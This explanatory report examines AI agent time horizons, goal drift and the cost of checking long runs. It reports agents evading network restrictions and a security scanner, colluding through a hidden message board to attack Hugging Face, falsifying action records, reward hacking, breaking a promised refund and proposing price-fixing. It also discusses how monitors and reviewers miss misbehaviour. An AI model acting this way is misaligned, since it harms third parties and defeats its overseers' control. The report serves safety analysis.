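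Time horizons can be far shorter in other fields. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models interpret images poorly. For one set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a model's chance of success and a job's price, which should reflect the hours the job takes.

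Witkin draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks involve no other agents, and they seldom require economical use of a limited resource or penalize a single mistake. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it.

METR tries to cover some of this in its November update. In one test, its staff scored new evaluations of AI systems that models had designed. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rates the evaluation design work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can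 meet that standard without being good enough to use.

These results don't include a time horizon, and it isn't clear that they could. A person may need a day to design an evaluation, but a design task half as long would require different judgments from the model as well as less work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

The best data on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026, November edition), which estimates how often coding agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

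Success rates vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring a model's training, but in only 35% at launching the training and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. By broader category, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

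These tasks are more realistic than METR's, but they were not assigned at random. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now give agents harder work of the same length, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid the kinds of work agents fail at.

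In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By October, agents working without help still failed to complete about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The two statements are compatible, because a system that can do some tasks of a given length may still fail at most of them, and the interns work under human direction.

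Epoch AI's staff reached a similar verdict when they tested six models on real tasks from their own work. None of the models met the standard the organisation expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### Do benchmarks overstate real horizons?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that figures like OpenAI's discredit the usual reading of METR's chart. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By his estimate, the horizon that METR's benchmark would imply for current models is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

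Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, while a researcher who knows the project may be far quicker. Naam reports an estimate that the researcher could be up to ten times faster. At that rate, an agent that completes a task that takes a newcomer five hours would save an OpenAI researcher only 30 minutes. That would still leave a gap of about three-fold unexplained.

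Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations. He derives them from Epoch AI's general index of model capabilities, on which a gain of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. They work out to roughly six to nine hours at 80% success, whereas the highest value he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Such extrapolation has held up reasonably well within the benchmark, however. Before METR's November update, Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, had used a similar index to put the best models at 30 to 40 hours, close to the working week that METR then reportedly found. The OpenAI data instead raise doubts about whether horizons on METR's tasks carry over to other work.

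The choice of 80% matters as well. A rough check is possible by running METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

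These estimates are crude because each curve has only two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the October value agrees with Naam's. The table suggests that at OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents complete half the time grew only somewhat more slowly than on METR's benchmark, while the length of tasks they complete reliably barely grew. This difference may explain why people disagree about how fast the same company is progressing.

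The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If one request in ten is so ambiguous that no agent could fulfil it, an agent needs 89% success on the others to reach 80% overall. With October's curve, this cuts the 80% horizon by about two thirds. Naam adjusts for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so his 16 minutes is higher than the figure OpenAI reports, but the size of the adjustment is necessarily uncertain.

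Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't justify handing over a week of ordinary work, and METR agrees. Its researchers write that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. They also write that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably need more help each time. The claim that real progress is slow is less well supported, because it depends on the 80% figures from one company over a few months, and that company's researchers may have changed what they asked for during that time.

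### Horizons and the length of calls

In the tasks METR used for its published horizons up to early 2026, the model has no exchange with a person after the start, so each attempt counts as one call in the sense used here. For these tasks, the time horizon is the amount of human working time a task can require and still have a 50% chance of being completed in a single call. It grew from seconds for GPT-3 to at least several hours for the leading models of 2026, even at the low end of METR's intervals.

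If different people could do the parts of a job separately, METR counts each part as its own task. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is therefore a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, searching 2,400 paragraphs for placebos would be a very short task, however long it took in total. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. Such work is the hardest to divide into narrow, stateless calls, and it is the kind of work on which the time horizon has grown.

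METR's time horizons don't prove that the work needs a long call, because METR gives the whole task to one agent and doesn't compare that with a chain of short calls that pass notes to each other. The horizons also don't measure the length of the record that someone would have to check.

METR's time horizons are only indirect evidence of whether a model can pursue a plan of its own within a single call. A model that repairs a complex system over hundreds of steps has to keep track of a goal and adapt its work to it, and it would need the same ability to pursue a goal that nobody gave it. The horizons measure this ability but don't show what goals a model has.

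For supervision, the 50% success rate in the definition matters as much as the hours, because a model fails half the time at its horizon and someone has to identify the failures. METR uses automatic tests to do this for its own tasks, and people check for cheating. Where no such test exists, a supervisor may have to judge work that would have taken a skilled person 12 hours.

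## What goes wrong in long runs, and who can check them?

A small, constant risk of error at each step adds up over a long run. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each step, a run of 8,000 steps has a 55% chance of containing at least one. Splitting the same steps into shorter runs wouldn't change the average number of mistakes if the risk stays constant, but there would be fewer mistakes if agents become less reliable as a run goes on.

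Experiments from 2025 mostly tested for this second problem, in which an agent loses track of its goal or its instructions. The most serious incidents of summer 2026 instead involved agents that kept working on tasks they couldn't complete by permitted means, and then used forbidden ones.

### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

An agent's goal drifts if its behaviour moves away from the goal in its instructions. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated investment fund. The agent traded stocks quarter by quarter, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Each stock suited only one of the two goals, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following. News articles and emails from investors contained arguments for the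 other goal, but no instructions to switch to it.

The score compares the agent's purchases with and without this pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, it scores 0.2. A score of 1 means complete drift. The researchers tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs of each variation. When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The drift nearly disappeared when the researchers added that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal".

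In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profits as a means to an end, then return to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. All four models drifted more after a longer first phase, but the amount of drift varied greatly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all the old stocks.

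To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and the agents drifted much less. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's side of it with random strings, drift increased with the number of such examples. This suggests that agents copy their own earlier behaviour, much as Sinha and colleagues found with running totals, and that what the agent did in the earlier text matters more than the text's length. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

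*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They showed practically no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reasoned before answering did better, but some recognised the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across all the variations.

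Long runs contain many handovers of this kind, for example when one agent continues another's work or starts from a summary after compaction. But 30 quarters is short by 2026 standards, so the good results provide little evidence about runs of several thousand steps.

Menon and colleagues also point out a drawback of resisting drift. An agent that sticks to its goal under pressure would stick to a harmful goal too, and might be harder to correct. Until now, agents have been unable to pursue any goal steadily, which has limited the damage a deceptive one could do.

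### Running a vending machine

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published a longer simulation called Vending-Bench in 2025. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It has to order goods by email, set prices, restock the machine and pay a fee of $2 a day. Each task is easy, but a full run uses over 20 million tokens. The model sees only about the last 30,000 tokens at any time, but it can save notes for later.

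Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. In one failed run, the agent assumed goods had arrived when they hadn't, couldn't restock the machine and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent reported it to the FBI as a financial crime. Agents rarely recovered from episodes like this.

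The breakdowns showed no clear relation to when the context window filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubted that memory limits caused them. Mittal (*How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by varying the number of steps and the context length separately. On simple tasks such as tracking account balances, success fell faster as steps were added when the model was given a shortened context than when it was given the whole history. In another task, agents followed a chain of links using a tool that revealed one link at a time. DeepSeek-V3 completed every four-link chain but only 27% of 16-link chains. Mittal's results are weak evidence about current agents because the tasks were artificial, the nine models were older or small, and the paper's text and table give different counts of the models that started out near-perfect.

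Newer models seldom break down in Vending-Bench. In a later version that covers a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and found that it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. When it competed with other agents, it also proposed that they all fix their prices. The agent kept pursuing its goal throughout the simulated year, and its misconduct served that goal.

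### Rules that lose their force

An agent can keep pursuing its goal but stop following the rules that came with it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in 4,416 trials of a simulated hunt for a software fault. Early in each trial, the model read eight rules. Three required something in every response, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the model wrote a long incident report, and a program checked it against the rules.

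In Gamage's main result, the share of Mistral Large 3's reports without bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while every report contained the incident number. A supervisor who checked only for required items would have missed the decline. Of the four models for which Gamage had results for individual rules over time, three obeyed the prohibitions less often as the run went on, but Google's Gemma 4 31B obeyed them almost perfectly throughout. The number of turns made little difference once Gamage allowed for the amount of text in the context, and descriptions of unneeded tools were especially harmful to compliance. Repeating the rules restored it.

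The 73% and 33% figures come from tests of a single formatting rule on one model, with contexts that reached only about 35,000 tokens. Gamage argues that a ban on revealing passwords would weaken in the same way, but didn't test this. Models probably get far more training in protecting passwords than in avoiding bullet points.

Compaction can remove a rule entirely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, explains that summaries are meant to keep what the task needs, so they can omit a rule that doesn't come up until the agent breaks it. In the earlier booking example, the scaffold kept the original instructions word for word. But if the user had said at step 50 that the agent must not touch last year's bookings, that remark would have been in the text the summary replaced. *Governance Decay* (2026) finds that compaction mostly removes rules specific to one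 workplace, while general norms survive, and recommends storing the workplace rules separately from the summary. Rules that are only implied are harder to store this way.

An agent may also follow a rule less reliably because the rule conflicts with its values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents readily broke instructions that went against security or privacy, but resisted pressure to act against those values. The rate of violations tended to rise over time, especially when the agents kept encountering code comments in favour of breaking the instructions. An organisation therefore can't assume that an agent that obeys its instructions at the start will keep obeying them.

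These experiments show agents getting worse over a run, though mostly on small tasks and with models that are no longer the best. Developers can also train against the problem, as OpenAI did with a model it had to pause.

### The model OpenAI paused

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. OpenAI let a limited number of its staff use the model under monitoring, and saw behaviour that none of its tests had revealed.

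In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which call for results on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions that kept it from reaching outside sites, found one and published the result. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it worked around the scanner. It stated what it was doing both to the user and in its reasoning trace.

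OpenAI had built its tests for models that work for shorter periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, so the tests had little persistence to detect. Its controls also handled actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. Every step of a long run can therefore look acceptable even if nobody would have approved the outcome.

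OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes. It turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models were worse at remembering them on long runs. It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. It also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, though OpenAI gave no detection rate. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a command to end every process the model had permission to end, which did nothing only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had not seen any serious circumvention of its safeguards.

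### 1,200 agents and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that post on 20 July and concluded the same day that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. In August, METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI published its own account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit faults in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to use a shared internal service as a message board. Within a week they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity began with tasks that were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks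 discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had said in June that developers train models on runs of a week at most, so he expected models to learn to pursue short-term reward rather than ambitious long-term goals. The attack largely fits that expectation, and shows how much harm agents can do to get a passing test score. But seeking their own reward doesn't easily explain why some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

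Part of the behaviour came from training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it exactly and received the reward. Run C had the same problem in the earlier example of the program that miscalculates dates. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that this kind of cheating had become more common as training went on.

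Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work. This is the most direct evidence that longer work leads to more serious misconduct. A constant risk per hour would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that the agents' behaviour got worse with time. The risk probably does rise on an impossible task, though, because an agent that has tried every legitimate approach can only continue with illegitimate ones. If so, it would help to set a time limit and to let the agent report that the task can't be done.

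### What does it cost to check a run?

An agent that takes 8,000 steps and writes 500 tokens at each produces 4 million tokens, somewhat more than the agent in the Horizon experiment wrote in seven weeks. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read it all, not counting the results of the tool steps. The reading speed is an assumption, and a generous one for text full of code and file names.

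Reading a random sample of the steps takes much less time than reading all of them. The table shows the chance that the sample contains at least one bad step, for different numbers of bad steps in the run.

| Share of steps read | Reading time | 1 bad step in the run | 10 bad steps | 100 bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 20 hours | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
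| 2% | 4 hours | 2% | 18% | 87% |

A reviewer can find bad habits, such as skipping tests, from a small sample of steps, but will usually miss a single forbidden upload. The percentages also assume that the reviewer recognises a bad step. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that goal drift is hard to detect because it develops gradually from actions that each look plausible. Someone who reads 160 scattered steps could therefore read several bad ones without noticing. A targeted search, such as one for every contact with an outside site, should find more of the serious problems in the same time, as long as the reviewer knows what to look for.

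Checking only the result can take even less work. A program can run a test suite in minutes, however long the agent worked. But such a check would not have caught OpenAI's incidents. The result that its model published without permission was so good that competitors used it in several later records, and the copied software matched the original exactly.

The remaining option is to have another model read the run. Reading the 4 million tokens once costs about $40 at GPT-6 Astra's list price, if the text is split into some 15 pieces to avoid the surcharge for long prompts. Paying a programmer for 200 hours would cost hundreds of times as much. But splitting the text makes it harder to notice a plan that spans several pieces, and a careful review takes more than one reading.

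METR's three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, one person would need about 195,000 hours to read them all, or nearly a century of full-time work. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the reading. They spent about $400,000 in free API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, though that total also covers their analysis of the message board.

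### What do model reviewers miss?

METR considers its dependence on model reviewers a serious limitation. One reviewing agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

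The reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The first reviewer's report didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first had perhaps overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. A second reviewer of the same kind may not help much if reviewers accept the agent's reasons as their own.

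When a model counts incidents, the count also depends on what the model is asked to look for. METR had a model search the transcripts for interest in tampering with the record, and it found such interest in at least 20% of them. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and also covered some other kinds of tampering, found around 50%.

The investigators noticed no case of a reviewer lying to them, but they couldn't rule it out. GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used as a reviewer, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and they weren't confident that they would have caught a lie. Still, METR says it couldn't have done a similar investigation in that time without AI help.

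None of this shows what share of misbehaviour a reviewer catches. Measuring that would require planting known misbehaviour in realistic long runs and counting how much of it a reviewer finds. OpenAI tried its usual automatic reviewer on some of the incident's transcripts and reports that the reviewer would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions, but does not say how many it would have missed.

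Monitors can also raise false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one step in 1,000 would interrupt the 8,000-step run eight times. Staff who get too many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its new monitor cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

People can also misjudge a correct alarm. On 27 June, eleven days before the agents set up the message board for the later attack, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents that were already using an improvised message board in the same kind of test, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

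### The case for long runs

Many long runs end without known harm. The Fermat proof and the Bun port produced useful work, and newer models resisted drift in the investment fund. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The agents also worked without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In later tests, ChatGPT's standard instructions and scaffold could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it. That figure comes from OpenAI and applies to one kind of test, but it suggests that the conditions of a run matter as much as its length.

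Long runs also leave detailed records. METR tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages from the board back to the actions that produced them. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. In their reasoning traces, the agents often wrote openly about breaking the rules. Such records let investigators work out what happened, which is often impossible when people break rules.

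Most transcripts, however, had small gaps, and in about 7% of them an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind, and in the cases it saw, the agents were trying to mislead the scorer, not people. The model reviewers missed some of the falsified entries, including those of the agent that had started the message board. Records also can't prevent harm unless someone reads them in time. OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity that led it to the attack until 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

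A finished result can be easier to check than thousands of fragments. In the iron-tablet example, a supervisor can read any of the 2,400 small answers in under a minute, but must still check whether the system combined them correctly. For the Fermat proof, two programs checked the entire result, so nobody had to read the six billion tokens that led to it. Few tasks can be checked so completely. Tests for most software cover only part of what matters, and a research report or business decision may have no test at all.

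Dividing the work doesn't necessarily prevent a shared plan, either. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and contexts, and each was supposed to work alone, but they coordinated through a service they could all write to, which OpenAI had provided for installing software. Staff had already seen agents exchange messages through it but hadn't blocked every way of doing so. Agents run in short calls could also coordinate this way if the calls shared a folder or a database.

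## Can long tasks still be done with short calls?

In November 2025, researchers at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin had a small, cheap language model carry out more than a million steps in a row without a mistake. Each call covered at most one step. This is the best evidence so far that short calls can complete very long tasks, though this task suited them unusually well.

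### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2*ᴰ* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. When leading reasoning models of 2025 had to list all the moves themselves, they usually managed five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, and failed with more.

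The scaffold gave each call the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, which the scaffold passed to the next call. A standard strategy alternates between two kinds of move: moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A call therefore needs the previous move only to work out which kind of move comes next.

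The model, GPT-4.1 mini, got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. Over the whole puzzle that would mean about a thousand mistakes, and a single one spoils the solution. The scaffold therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose an answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one possible wrong answer. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which the wrong one wins, and the winner always has exactly *k* more votes than the loser. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))*ᵏ* to 1, and the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

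*P* = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)⁻*ˢ*

With 99% accuracy and a required lead of three votes, the odds of choosing the correct move at each step are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Accuracy of one answer | Lead of 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes | 8 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 98% |
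| 99% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 34% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | almost 0% | 35% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, a task 100 times as long needs a lead one vote larger. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which required over three million answers in total. They also threw out any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because confused answers tended to look like that.

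Voting needs so few calls only because each call makes one move. If a call with 99% accuracy per move had to list 1,000 moves, only about one list in 23,000 would be free of mistakes, and the scaffold could need a very large number of calls before two lists agreed.

Voting also can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes. If the model prefers the same wrong move 60% of the time, that move wins 77% of the time when a move needs a three-vote lead to win, and 96% of the time when it needs an eight-vote lead. In the experiment, one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. Voting protects against occasional slips but not against scheming, because a harmful aim that showed up in most of a model's answers would also win the votes.

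### Why the puzzle was the easy case

Meyerson and colleagues told the model how to solve the puzzle. They were testing whether models can follow a plan for a million steps. They leave open how a system would find the plan or the right way to divide a task. They also acknowledge that an ordinary program of a few lines can solve the puzzle.

The puzzle has two other convenient features. Every step has one right answer, so the scaffold can count votes by checking whether answers match exactly, whereas two good paragraphs of a report would almost never match. The position of the 20 disks also contains everything the next call needs to know about the previous moves, even after half a million of them. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) shows that if a handoff between calls lost something essential once in 100,000 times, the chance of finishing the puzzle would be about 1 in 36,000,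 however good the voting.

Few long tasks have a state this compact. In the earlier example of a booking program, a useful note to the next call would have to include the failed attempt to convert times inside the database, but the attempt's importance may not be clear when the model writes the note.

### Models that call themselves on parts of a text

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split its input. The scaffold stores the input as a variable in a Python program and at first gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to further model calls. The results go into other variables, and only a short excerpt of what the code prints enters the model's context. The model puts its final answer in a variable, which the scaffold returns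 to the user.

For the question about iron tablets, such a model could write a loop, perhaps ten lines long, that sends each of the 2,400 paragraphs to a smaller model and asks whether the paragraph mentions a placebo.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5 mini for the sub-calls. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Task | Input in tokens | One GPT-5 call | Compaction | Text in a variable, no sub-calls | Text in a variable, with sub-calls |
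|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24 ($0.13) | 58 ($1.31) | 58 ($0.18) | 62 ($0.11) |
| Questions that need several of 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | doesn't fit | 70.5 ($0.57) | 88 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Classifying nearly every line and combining the results | 131,000 | 44 ($0.14) | 46 ($0.13) | 36 ($0.37) | 56 ($0.43) |
| Finding all pairs of entries that meet a condition | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58 ($0.33) |

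When the answer is in a few places in the text, most of the gain comes from keeping the text out of the context window and searching it with code, and the sub-calls add little. They help much more when the answer depends on nearly every line, because keyword searches can't classify lines by meaning.

The median recursive run was cheaper than the median single call, but some long, difficult runs raised the average cost. On the line-classifying task, the recursive system cost three times as much as one call and scored 12 points higher. The comparison with compaction is a little unfair because a much smaller model wrote the summaries. GPT-5's window was 272,000 tokens, and newer models handle long inputs better, so the recursive system's advantage on the two shorter tasks has probably shrunk.

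Splitting can make results worse and slower when the task doesn't need it. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated some of these tests with other models. With splitting, DeepSeek V3.2's score on the line-classifying task rose from 0% to 42.1%. But when it only had to find one phrase in a long text, its accuracy fell from 100% to 70%, and the time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to almost six minutes. Each result comes from a single run of 20 questions, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the slowdown is too large to be chance.

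Models don't reliably choose a good split, either. Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.2 on hard reasoning problems made of interdependent parts. The recursive version raised the overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 but lowered the mathematics score from 26 to 5.6. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32 and the overall score to 65.6.

In theory, the big gains come from deep recursion, where sub-calls make their own sub-calls and so on, as in Christiano's HCH. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a fixed number of levels gives a model no more power than a single context with summaries would, whereas unlimited depth lets it solve much harder classes of problems. Those problems can take an exponential number of steps, so solving them may be impractical. In practice, going from one level to three raised GPT-5's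 score on the pairs task from 58 to 76, but lowered the score of Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, on the code repository task from 56 to 44. Qwen3-Coder made many syntax errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them.

### How helper agents differ from the older proposals

Helper agents in products such as Claude Code and Codex resemble factored cognition in some ways. Each works in its own context window and sends back only a report, and the parent agent can write new sub-questions as it goes, as a person in HCH would.

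The main difference is that nothing limits the size of each piece. A person in Ought's thought experiment had 15 minutes, while a helper may read hundreds of files, run commands and work for an hour, on an assignment as broad as "find out why the tests fail". The supervisor gets a long record for each helper, and the parent has read none of these records in full. The helpers are separate from each other, but each one is an ordinary long call.

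Developers use helpers mainly to keep the parent's context clean, and even for that purpose they don't always pay. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, compared one agent with several on top of Codex's scaffold. They describe a run as a network in which each step links to the later steps that depend on it. A "bridge" is a link whose removal would cut the network in two, so a helper that takes over the work beyond a bridge needs very little from the parent. Their own system, SAIGE, starts a helper only where it predicts a bridge. These are the scores with GPT-5.6 Luna:

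| Type of task | One agent | Three earlier multi-agent systems | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a whole code repository | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday assignments | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

A single agent did best on both kinds of programming, where almost every step depends on earlier ones. Helper agents were useful for research and everyday assignments, which are easier to divide into separate parts, but adding more of them soon stopped helping. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SAIGE scored 71.8 on everyday assignments with at most four agents and no further delegation. It scored 56.8 with six agents and three levels of delegation, and used twice as many input tokens.

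### What splitting did to safety scores

A model that gets only part of a question may also behave less safely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this on six models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models answered questions about social bias, common misconceptions, flattery (telling users what they want to hear) and when to refuse a request. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop, and the second had a critic review the first answer. In the third, map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered them in separate calls, and combined the results in a final call.

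Across 60,112 answers, the ReAct loop and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. Map-reduce lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 each lost about 15 points, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. The worst results were on common misconceptions, where the share of truthful answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. On refusals, map-reduce did slightly better than direct answers.

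Much of the fall seems to come from the test's format. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the calls that worked on the sub-questions almost never received the options. The final call received them but had to choose using answers written without them. Gringras reran 200 questions on bias and misconceptions with five of the models and gave every call the options.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with the options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
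|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

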